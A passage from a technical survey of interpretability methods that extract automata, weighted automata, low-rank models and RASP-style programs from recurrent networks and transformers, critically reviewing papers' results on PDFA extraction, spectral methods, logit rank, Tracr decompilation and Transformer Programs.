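| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, lengths | 0.99 | extremely small |

With ten digits, no test found a difference. The distributions may still differ slightly, but tests on samples of this size would normally have detected a discrepancy of a few percentage points in one of the bins. The PDFA was therefore a good substitute for GPT-2 on this narrow task.

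With 994 tokens, the PDFA passed only the ten-bin test, which compares how often each first digit after the decimal point occurs. It failed the twenty-bin test, which also compares whether the second digit is below five, and it got the lengths of the numbers wrong. Numbers from Outlines, a tool for constrained generation, differed from GPT-2's even in the ten-bin test ($p = 3 \times 10^{-33}$). Extracting the PDFA and drawing 10,000 numbers from it took 308 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for Outlines.

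The time limit may explain part of the failure, since the extraction may have stopped before it found all the states. The quantization is another likely cause. Each interval is one percentage point wide, but with 994 tokens the average probability is only about 0.1%. Most tokens therefore fall into the lowest interval, and two prefixes can share a state even if the model ranks hundreds of tokens differently after them. The one-state automaton for SPiCe 1 had the same weakness, even though it had only 20 symbols. A finer quantization would separate such prefixes, but it would require more states and more queries to the model.

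## Weighted automata and low-rank models of language models

A PDFA is in exactly one state at a time, so it needs another state for every prediction it has to keep apart. A weighted automaton has a vector of real numbers instead, and similar predictions can correspond to similar vectors. It consists of a start vector $\alpha_0$, an end vector $\alpha_\infty$ and one square matrix $M_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$. The value of a string is the product

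$$A(\sigma_1 \cdots \sigma_n) = \alpha_0^\top M_{\sigma_1} M_{\sigma_2} \cdots M_{\sigma_n}\, \alpha_\infty .$$

Each symbol multiplies the current vector by a matrix, and the end vector turns the result into a number. The length of the vectors is the automaton's dimension. Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, give an example with dimension two:

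$$\alpha_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \alpha_\infty = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_a = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac16 \\ 0 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac13 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After `a` the vector is (1/2, 1/6), and after `ab` it is (1/24, 5/24), so `ab` has probability 5/24 × 1/4 = 5/96. Two paths through the automaton produce `ab`, and the matrix product adds their probabilities. A PDFA has only one path for each string, because each row of each matrix has at most one non-zero entry. Weighted automata in general may also have negative weights, in which case paths can cancel each other and the entries of the vector are no longer probabilities.

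Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that weighted automata compute the same functions as one type of recurrent network with its non-linear steps removed.

### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The Hankel matrix of a function $f$ on strings has a row for every prefix $u$, a column for every suffix $v$, and the entry $H(u,v) = f(uv)$. It is L*'s observation table extended to all strings, with numbers in the cells. Its rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Carlyle and Paz, and also Fliess, proved in the 1970s that a weighted automaton can compute $f$ if and only if this rank is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has dimension equal to the rank.

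Take the function that counts the ones in a binary string. Part of its Hankel matrix looks like this:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix 1 | Suffix 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. In general, the row of a prefix with $k$ ones is $k$ times the row of `1` minus $(k-1)$ times the row of the empty string, so the infinite matrix has rank two. A weighted automaton can keep the vector $(1, k)$, leave it unchanged on `0`, and add the first entry to the second on `1`. With discrete states, every count needs its own state, so no finite set is enough and L* would add states forever.

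*Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (Kaznatcheev and Panangaden, 2020) shows that a weighted automaton using arithmetic modulo two can be much smaller or much larger than an equivalent non-deterministic automaton, which may follow several paths at once and accepts if any of them succeeds. If an 80-bit string is valid when the number of positions where both halves have a one is odd, a weighted automaton of dimension 42 is enough, while a non-deterministic automaton needs at least 262,144 states. If the string is instead valid when its halves differ, a non-deterministic automaton needs only 82 states, while a weighted automaton needs a dimension of about a trillion. A weighted automaton is compact only when the function has the right linear structure, and whether language models have it is an empirical question.

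### Spectral extraction

The proof of the rank theorem shows how to construct the automaton from a finite block of the Hankel matrix. Spectral extraction applies this construction to a trained network:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes.
2. Run the network on every prefix joined to every suffix, and enter the results in a matrix $H$. For each symbol $\sigma$, fill a second matrix $H_\sigma$ with the values for the prefix, then $\sigma$, then the suffix.
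3. Factorize $H$ into a tall matrix $P$ and a wide matrix $S$, with $H \approx PS$ and only $r$ columns in $P$. A singular value decomposition does this. It splits $H$ into layers of rank one, each with a singular value that measures its size, and one keeps the $r$ largest.
4. Compute $M_\sigma = P^{+} H_\sigma S^{+}$ for each symbol, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which stands in for an inverse when a matrix is not square. The row of the empty prefix gives $\alpha_0^\top$ after multiplication by $S^{+}$, and the column of the empty suffix gives $\alpha_\infty$ after multiplication by $P^{+}$.

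For the counting function, the prefixes ε and `1` and the same two suffixes are enough. They give

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1 = H^{-1} H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

if one takes $P = H$ and lets $S$ be the identity. The start vector is (0, 1), and each `1` moves it on to (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and so on. The end vector (1, 0) picks out the first entry, which is the count. Eight different strings, none longer than three symbols, therefore determine the value of every binary string.

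Lecorvé and Motlíček extracted weighted automata from recurrent language models in 2012 by clustering the networks' hidden vectors together with the last symbol read. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2019), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, instead used spectral extraction, which needs only queries to the network. A larger study by Eyraud and Ayache covers recurrent language models for 62 data sets. Of these, 48 came from random probabilistic machines in the PAutomaC competition and 14 from the SPiCe competition, which also supplied Weiss and colleagues with test cases. The networks had two recurrent layers of 400 units, and the matrices used for extraction had up to 3,000 prefixes and as many suffixes. Strings sampled from the network made better prefixes and suffixes than random strings. On the PAutomaC problems, the automaton and the network disagreed about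 the most probable next symbol an average of 26% of the time with sampled strings, compared with 34% with random ones.

Eyraud and Ayache write that most of these disagreement rates were below 20%, but their detailed results show rates that low for only 21 of the 62 problems, all from PAutomaC. On the SPiCe problems, the rate was between 54% and 83%, except for one at 22%. N-gram models did about as well as the weighted automata on PAutomaC and clearly better on SPiCe, especially with large alphabets. Computation also grew with the alphabet, because every symbol needs its own matrix $H_\sigma$. Runs with the largest blocks finished on only three SPiCe problems, and the researchers left out a fifteenth SPiCe problem, which had 6,722 symbols.

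Eyraud and Ayache infer that the networks compute something close to a finite-state machine, because the singular values fell steeply and then stayed near zero. This is convincing for PAutomaC, where the number of large singular values was often close to the number of states in the machine that generated the data. It is much less convincing for SPiCe. On one SPiCe problem, only four singular values were large, yet the best automaton they found disagreed with the network after 83% of prefixes. A likely reason is that the matrix entries are probabilities of whole strings, so a low-rank approximation can reproduce the matrix almost perfectly and still miss most of what the network predicts after a long prefix. Small errors were uninformative for Baumgartner and Verwer for the same reason.

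There is little evidence on transformers. Eyraud and colleagues, who organized the TAYSIR competition, used spectral extraction as their baseline for language models, so the winning team's 1,412-state machine for the transformer was a modest improvement on a weighted automaton. They had left out networks that their baselines reproduced almost perfectly, so the competition understates how often such methods succeed.

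Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to extract a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer. They rewrite attention as a recurrent network that keeps running totals for the numerator and denominator of the weighted average, then apply spectral extraction. The recurrent network handles one query vector at a time, so it describes how attention computes its output at one position but does not provide a single state for the whole string. The matrix used for extraction has a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, that means 2.5 billion of each. They have not tried the method on a real transformer.

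### From probabilities to logits

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, also use a matrix of prefixes and suffixes, but fill it with logits. Each row corresponds to a history $h$, and each column to a future $f$ paired with a possible next token $z$. The entry is the model's logit for $z$ after reading $h$ and then $f$, minus the average logit over all tokens at that point. A model has logit rank $d$ if every such matrix, for any choice of histories and futures, has rank at most $d$. The entries do not shrink as strings get longer, so long histories count as much as short ones.

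Suppose a model over {0, 1} raises the log-odds of another `1` by a fixed amount each time a `1` appears. Its logits depend linearly on the count, so its logit rank is two. A PDFA would need infinitely many states, because every count leads to a different prediction.

Low logit rank is equivalent to a simple kind of recurrent model. For texts of fixed length, Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has logit matrices of rank at most $d$ exactly if one can write it as

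$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t\, x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,\,t}\; x_{t-1},$$

where the state $x_t$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The token at position $t$ selects a matrix, and this matrix updates the state. The model is a time-varying version of the input-switched affine network, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a recurrent network that people could interpret. It differs from a weighted automaton in two respects. The matrices may change from one position to the next, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities. Because of the softmax, any state gives a valid distribution, whereas a truncated weighted automaton can give a string a negative "probability".

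A transformer's last layer computes all next-token logits from one vector, so a matrix that covers only the next token can't have a rank above the width of that vector. This limit doesn't apply to the larger matrix of histories and futures, since each future requires a new run of the network. Golowich and colleagues computed the singular values of such matrices for five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma and the non-transformer Mamba. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The $i$-th singular value fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above ½ for most matrices.

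If $\alpha$ is above ½, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix grows, but if it is below ½, the necessary rank grows with the matrix. OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had $\alpha \approx 0.536$, while an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo had about 0.374, so training creates the structure. But an $\alpha$ just above ½ is a weak form of low rank, because the error of the best approximation falls as the rank to the power ½ − α, which is −0.036 for OLMo-7b. If that law held at every rank, halving the error would require a rank more than 200 million times as large.

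A second experiment is better evidence that the structure is real. The researchers approximated the row for a Wikipedia passage as a linear combination of the rows for other passages. They then generated 15-token continuations of the passage by running OLMo-1b only on the other passages and combining the logits. The predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. Even combinations of sequences of randomly shuffled tokens beat these baselines. Coefficients fitted only to the next token did well on the first token but much worse on later ones. However, to find the coefficients, the researchers had to run the model on the target passage with other futures, so the method did not work from the other passages alone.

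Part of the low-rank structure may come from language itself. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares language models with the next-token distributions found in text. An approximation with logits of rank 2,560 fitted these distributions far better than the largest trained models did, although the output layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model allows the same rank. The result covers only single next tokens, and it is not known whether the fit would hold for a larger sample of contexts.

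### Learning a low-rank model by queries

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) turns the observation into an extraction method. Sampled text alone is not enough, because a model of logit rank two can already encode a noisy version of Parity that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples. The learner may therefore query the logits after any string. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

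1. For each position, sample many histories from the model and select a small basis of them, such that small multiples of the basis rows add up to the others. Compare rows only on a short list of futures.
2. To continue a text, find the combination of basis histories that matches it, combine their logits in the same way, and sample the next token from the result.
3. Check the combinations against the model on newly sampled futures. If they disagree on some future, add it to the list and start again.

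The third step resembles the handling of counterexamples in L*. Every added future must reveal a new direction in a $d$-dimensional space, so the algorithm can add only about $d$ futures per position. In the second step, unlike in L*, coefficients can grow exponentially with the length of the text if the algorithm computes each combination from the previous one. It therefore uses linear programming to solve for the combinations at all positions together, with no coefficient larger than two in absolute value.

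The guarantee covers models whose logit rank is only approximately low. If matrices of rank $d$ match the model's logits with an average error of $\epsilon$, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a model that can be sampled efficiently. The total variation distance between this model and the original, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of texts, is at most a polynomial in $\epsilon$, $d$, the vocabulary size and the text length.

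Golowich and colleagues tested the assumption on OLMo2-1b with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens. For ranks from 5 to 500, the average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At this rate, a hundredfold increase in rank lowers the error by only about 37%, and halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as large. The error was almost the same for matrices with half or a quarter as many entries, which suggests that it would not rise much for larger matrices.

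The theorem requires the error to fall as $1/d^{C}$ for some sufficiently large constant $C$, but the measured error falls much more slowly, at about $1/d^{0.1}$. Even if the bound on the distance were only the error times the rank, it would grow as $d^{0.9}$ at the measured rate, so a higher rank would make the guarantee worse. Since the distance can never exceed one, the bound would soon be uninformative. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the difference in exponents but still regard their result as the first such guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. That is a fair description of the assumption's form, but the measurements do not support any useful bound for OLMo2-1b itself.

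The algorithm can still produce a model that generates text. A simplified version, applied to TinyStories-8M, a network with about 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, produced a model of rank 4,000. Prompted with "Once upon a time", this model generated a story about a young bear that was upset but "still soundly looked down the newspaper". Another story introduced a family in a big house and continued, "One day was a little girl". Individual phrases are mostly grammatical and stay near the subject, but some sentences break down and the events make little sense. The paper includes only two short samples and does not report how closely the model matches the network.

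### What a reader can do with a vector state

A linear state permits exact calculations. The update can be written as a matrix applied to the old state plus a fixed vector for the new token. Every logit is then a sum of one term for the starting state and one for each earlier token, so each token's contribution can be calculated, although later tokens also transform the terms of earlier ones. The non-linear layers of a transformer do not allow such a simple decomposition. Equivalence is also easier to check. Eyraud and Ayache note that weighted automata can be compared and minimized efficiently, whereas the corresponding problems are undecidable for some recurrent networks.

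For very small tasks, the state vectors of a weighted automaton can explain a network quite well. In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) compared the hidden states of several kinds of network, including encoder transformers, with those of weighted automata on Parity and two simpler languages. The networks' states corresponded to the automata's, but for transformers this held only after Llarena broke their computation into a sequence of steps. Llarena concludes that one can explain how such a network solves its task without assigning meaning to individual neurons. The automata had at most two dimensions, and the target languages were known in advance.

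The obvious objection to a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M is that, written out in full, it would be larger than the original network and too large for anyone to read. The matrix for a single token would have 16 million entries (4,000 × 4,000), twice the number of parameters in the network. The copy would need such a matrix for every token in the vocabulary, and possibly different ones at each position.

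Even in two dimensions, the individual entries of a state vector have no meaning of their own, because different automata can compute the same function. The counting function, for example, has one automaton with the states $(1, k)$ and another with the states $(k, k+1)$. More generally, for any invertible matrix $R$, replacing $\alpha_0^\top$ by $\alpha_0^\top R$, each $M_\sigma$ by $R^{-1} M_\sigma R$, and $\alpha_\infty$ by $R^{-1}\alpha_\infty$ leaves the value of every string unchanged. In a minimal DFA, by contrast, only the names of the states are arbitrary, and one can describe each state by the continuations it accepts.

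Directions or distances within the space could still carry meaning, since they do not depend on single entries. Golowich and colleagues found that histories with similar rows usually had related content, and that many of the linear relations between histories held across different language models. They leave open whether one can extract concepts from these vectors. Until someone does, a low-rank model with thousands of dimensions is useful for calculating what a language model will do, but a reader can learn little from it that they could not learn from the network's own activations.

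## RASP and transformers built to be read as programs

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose steps, unlike those of an automaton, have counterparts in a transformer. RASP gave researchers a notation for what a transformer might compute, and several groups have since tried to obtain such programs from actual weights.

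### The three operations of RASP

A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens of the input and their positions (counted from 0). It builds new sequences of the same length with three operations:

- Select takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition. For each position, it marks all positions whose key satisfies the condition together with this position's query.
- Aggregate takes these marks and a sequence of values, and gives each position the average of the values it has marked.
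- A position-wise function computes a new value at each position from the values already there, for example by adding them.

Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head, and position-wise functions correspond to the feed-forward part of a layer. RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Suppose a program has to count how often each character occurs in a string. Averaging makes this slightly awkward, since the average of any number of ones is still one. The program therefore expects a marker, §, at the front of the string and includes it in every selection:

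```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share = aggregate(same, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
count = 1 / share - 1
```

The first line marks, for each position, the § and every position with the same character. The second line averages a sequence that is 1 at the § and 0 elsewhere, so a character that occurs $c$ times gets $1/(c+1)$. The third line turns this share back into $c$. On the input `§egg`, the three letters get these values:

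| Position | § | e | g | g | share | count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | marked | marked | | | 1/2 | 1 |
| g | marked | | marked | marked | 1/3 | 2 |
| g | marked | | marked | marked | 1/3 | 2 |

The program needs one attention head in one layer. In general, each aggregation needs a head in a later layer than its inputs, so a RASP program gives an upper limit on the size of transformer that a task requires. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of these sizes on eight tasks. The best ones exceeded 99.5% accuracy on every task except ranking tokens by frequency, where they reached 96.0%.

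A RASP program shows one way a transformer could solve a task, but training may find another. The trained networks' attention patterns clearly matched the RASP solution only for counting with a marker, and partly matched it for reversing a string. On sorting, transformers with one layer fewer than the RASP program required did just as well, apparently by counting each token of the small alphabet and using the counts to work out which token belonged in each place.

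RASP is also more permissive than real transformers. It allows any condition in a selection and any computable function at a position, and it spreads attention evenly over the marked positions. Two stricter dialects allow exact proofs. B-RASP has only true-or-false values, and its attention looks up the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that B-RASP recognizes exactly the star-free languages, so it cannot express Parity. C-RASP counts how many positions so far meet a condition, and can add, subtract and compare these counts. It can recognize balanced brackets of any depth by checking that no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and that the totals are equal at the end. Yang and Chiang (2024) proved in *Counting Like Transformers* that every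 C-RASP program compiles into a softmax transformer that works at any input length, and that fixed-precision transformers can be translated back into C-RASP. According to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), this equivalence holds separately for each number of layers.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that C-RASP can express only linear conditions on counts, so it cannot test whether the square of the number of `a`s is at least the number of `b`s. C-RASP still seems a better guide than B-RASP to what transformers learn. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) notes that B-RASP can express languages that transformers do not learn efficiently, such as one that requires recalling the last bit written to a memory. Researchers conjecture that C-RASP captures the tasks on which transformers generalize to longer inputs.

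### Compiling programs and learning to reverse the compiler

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many heads and layers a program needs, but not the weights. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Tracr* (2023), produces the weights as well. The notes *Laboratory for Interpretability* (2025) describe its procedure in six steps:

1. Break the program into single operations.
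2. Work out which values each operation can output.
3. Assign each operation to an attention or a feed-forward block.
4. Arrange the blocks in layers.
5. Fill the gaps with blocks that do nothing.
6. Write the weights for every block.

Tracr handles only part of RASP. As Yang and Chiang point out, it needs a maximum string length and reproduces position-wise functions only approximately. Researchers mainly use it to test interpretability methods, because they know exactly which program a compiled network runs. *TracrBench* supplies 121 such programs with their weights.

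Compiled networks can also be used to train a second network to recover programs from weights. Fixed rules could reverse Tracr, but Baker (2023) notes in *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, that they would work only on Tracr's output. A learned decompiler might generalize. Baker generated several hundred thousand random RASP programs of up to 15 lines, compiled them, and split their weights into blocks of up to 512 numbers, then trained a network with 774 million parameters to predict the program from these blocks.

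On new programs, it predicted 73% of the tokens correctly but got fewer than 0.5% of the programs entirely right. Even on the programs it had trained on, it got only about 10% entirely right. The token score somewhat understates its accuracy, since one missing line puts all later lines in the wrong place. Many errors involved position-wise functions, which are hard to tell apart because Tracr can merge several of them into a single feed-forward block.

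In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) had more success with about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. In one case, it wrote an absolute value where the original program replaced negative numbers with zero. The two are equivalent there because the input was a count, which is never negative.

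The programs were shorter than many of Baker's, which probably made the task easier. It probably also helped that this decompiler writes one token at a time and can fit later lines to earlier ones, whereas Baker's predicts the whole program at once. When Thurnherr and Riesen gave their decompiler the correct beginning of the program at each step instead of its own output, only 41% of the results were equivalent. Lauro Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, and colleagues also trained networks to read other networks' weights. According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they used these networks to generate RASP and to detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviours) in image models.

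These results provide little evidence about ordinary transformers. Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates and leaves most weights at zero, so the structure of the program is still visible in the weights. Gradient descent produces dense weights, and several features can share the same directions. A decompiler trained on Tracr's output has not been trained on weights like these. Because it can only output programs, it would still produce one for them, even if the network's computation has no short description. Running the program and the network on the same inputs would test whether their outputs match, but a match would not show that the network computes them the same way.

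Baker tried to narrow the gap with two further kinds of training data. One consists of compiled networks compressed so that their variables overlap. The other consists of new networks trained from scratch to imitate a compiled one. But these new networks learn to match the output of every block, so they inherit the original program's division into steps, whereas an ordinary transformer learns only from the final answers.

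Decompiler size is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's best decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. They also admit that even a correct RASP program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person minutes to understand.

### Transformer Programs

Instead of decompiling a finished network, one can restrict a transformer before training so that it is bound to end up as a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, did this with three main constraints:

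- Every intermediate result is a named variable with its own coordinates. Blocks add new variables and never overwrite old ones.
- Each attention head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. A rule assigns one key value to each query value, and the head copies from the nearest position that matches. Some heads count the matches instead.
- Each feed-forward block is a lookup table that reads a small, fixed number of variables, two in their algorithmic tasks.

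Gradient descent cannot choose directly between discrete options such as which variable to read, so during training the network learns a probability for each option and computes with a weighted mixture of them. Lowering a temperature during training pushes each mixture towards a single option. After training, the network keeps only the most probable option for each choice. Each attention rule then becomes a Python function made of if-statements, and the program scores each answer by adding up numerical weights from a final table.

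The program for one small task is easy to follow. The input alternates letters and numbers, as in `a1b2b2a`, and the network must output the number that followed the last letter's earlier appearance, which is 1 here. The program has two heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, and the second finds a number whose copied token is the current letter. The program made no errors on the test set.

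Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with sequences of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. They reached at least 98% accuracy on six of them and 75.7% on frequency ranking. This accuracy is per token, so it can be high even when many answers contain an error. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained their own versions, included two addition tasks, and measured how often the whole answer was right. They then changed the training, mostly by adding rare cases to the data, and searched the resulting models for remaining errors.

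| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) | Whole answers after changes (%) | Error still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | no |
| Sorting | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | no |
| Reversal | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 | yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.4 | 95.8 | 96.5 | yes |
| Double histogram | 98.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 | no |
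| Frequency ranking | 82.9 | 16.5 | 57.6 | yes |
| Addition | 75.1 | 2.7 | 76.3 | yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.5 | 39.7 | 84.2 | yes |

These are the best models for each task, and other training runs often did worse. The improvement on frequency ranking is hard to interpret, because the later test set contained more ties and the score is for the network before its choices became discrete. "No" means only that Lee and colleagues found no error among inputs of up to eight tokens, including any boundary markers.

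In the histogram task, the counting task from above, readable code helped explain an error. The first program had a perfect test score, but given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered six at every position. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its table of possible answers stopped at six because the training data contained no count of seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

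The frequency-ranking program shows the limits of this readability. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position. Without one of the program's counts, 3 scored 15.89 and 4 scored 15.80. That count correctly found four 4s, but its learned weights lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and that of 4 by only 1.45, so the program chose 4. Lee and colleagues explained this error but did not recover the program's overall method for ranking, which is spread over more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components.

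Transformers built to be readable also tend to be less accurate. Friedman and colleagues found that standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer sequences and a larger vocabulary. They attribute the gap more to the training procedure than to the constraints, because they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many tasks. Lee and colleagues' experiments support this. On addition, one network got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right. Further training, until the choices were nearly discrete, gave 56.1%.

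The method can handle some natural language. Friedman and colleagues trained a program to label the names of people, organizations and places in news articles. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for always choosing each word's most common label. The transformer's small lead over that simple rule suggests that it was a weak baseline, so the comparison does not show that the constraints don't hurt performance on language. The program is also more like a long list of clues than an algorithm. For example, a preceding "at" or "In" raises the score for a place name.

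*Adaptive Transformer Programs*, by Quoc-Vinh Lai-Dang, Taemin Kang and Seungah Son (ICLR 2025), keeps the discrete choices that convert into code and tries to make training more reliable. It smooths the transition from soft to discrete choices, lets attention take uncertainty into account, and makes the counting heads sensitive to position. When Lee and colleagues implemented these changes for frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, and each of the five runs scored lower than all five runs of the original method. Their implementation may differ from the paper's, but the gains evidently do not carry over easily.

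### Formulas from the Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs use categories and small whole numbers, so they are a poor fit for arithmetic on real numbers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer for such tasks. Each of its variables is a single number. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and a feed-forward block usually computes one number from two others. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. As in Transformer Programs, gradually lowering the temperature makes the choices discrete.

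The code does not follow directly from the weights. Zhang and colleagues infer what each part does from its behaviour on a validation set:

1. For each attention head, test whether it nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. For each feed-forward block, record inputs and outputs and search for a short formula that fits them. This is called symbolic regression.
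3. Start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable by its rule or formula until only the input is left.

One task is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. The extracted code contains the line `V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61`, which nobody would write by hand. After substitution and rounding, the whole program reduces to

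$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1},$$

which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. The exceptions were bit addition (99%), balanced brackets (98%), division by three (67%) and a physics task about magnetism (2%). MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the 24. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer also handles continuous quantities, and its programs had small errors on five further tasks such as moving averages and falling objects. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules have no formula in the symbols available to the search, such as recognizing palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method. They compare the method with MIPS rather than an ordinary transformer, so the results do not show how much its constraints reduce accuracy.

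Some of the tasks are also easier than they sound. For a simulated spring, the extracted rule is $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, which uses the two previous outputs. If the network can also read its previous output on Parity, it only has to combine that output with the current bit, which would explain its perfect score there. Without access to previous outputs, a task that combines information from the whole string may need more layers as the string gets longer, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

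They also changed the constraints to see whether the network would learn a different algorithm. When they hid the two previous outputs in the spring task, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$, which follows from the first rule by substitution. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally computes $x_{t-1} + \max(0, x_t - x_{t-1})$. Without feed-forward blocks, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number directly.

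The extracted program thus depends on the constraints as well as the task, because many different programs can perform the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers from each program, and all 600 had at least 96% accuracy.

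A Transformer Program or a Discrete Transformer therefore provides no evidence about how an ordinary transformer trained on the same data computes its answers, even if the two models' answers match. Finding that out requires starting from the ordinary transformer's weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They use D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that keeps softmax attention so that the program can begin as a faithful copy of the trained network.

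## Translating a trained transformer into a program

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the trained network as a D-RASP program that gives the same outputs but is usually far too long to read. They then delete and simplify parts of the program as long as its outputs hardly change. The method works on models built like GPT-2, which process text from left to right and have a learned vector for every position.

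Huang and colleagues judge the simplified program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. If the task is to copy a string, every symbol of the copy counts, so one different symbol makes the whole string a mismatch. They consider a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they chose by common sense. The threshold is stricter when more positions count. If 100 positions count and errors are independent, the program may differ from the network at about one position in a thousand, but if only the final answer counts, it may differ on one answer in ten. The test strings are random and have up to 150 symbols, three times the maximum length in training.

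### Variables and operations in D-RASP

D-RASP has two types of variable. An activation variable $v$ holds a vector $v(i)$ for each position $i$. A selector $\alpha$ holds a number $\alpha(i,s)$ for each pair of positions, which is the score that position $i$ gives to position $s$. Every program starts with two activation variables. The vector `token`$(i)$ has one entry per symbol of the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and `pos`$(i)$ encodes the position itself in the same way. Four operations produce everything else:

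- `select` compares a query variable with a key variable through a matrix $A$, giving $\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$. A second form uses only the key, with a row vector $b$ and $\alpha(i,s) = b\, v_k(s)$.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, turns the sums into softmax weights, and averages a variable $w$ under those weights:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{is}\, w(s), \qquad a_{is} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s) + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s)\big)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s') + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s')\big)} .$$

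- `element_wise_op` applies a function $f$ to the variables at one position, $v(i) = f(v_1(i), \dots, v_r(i))$.
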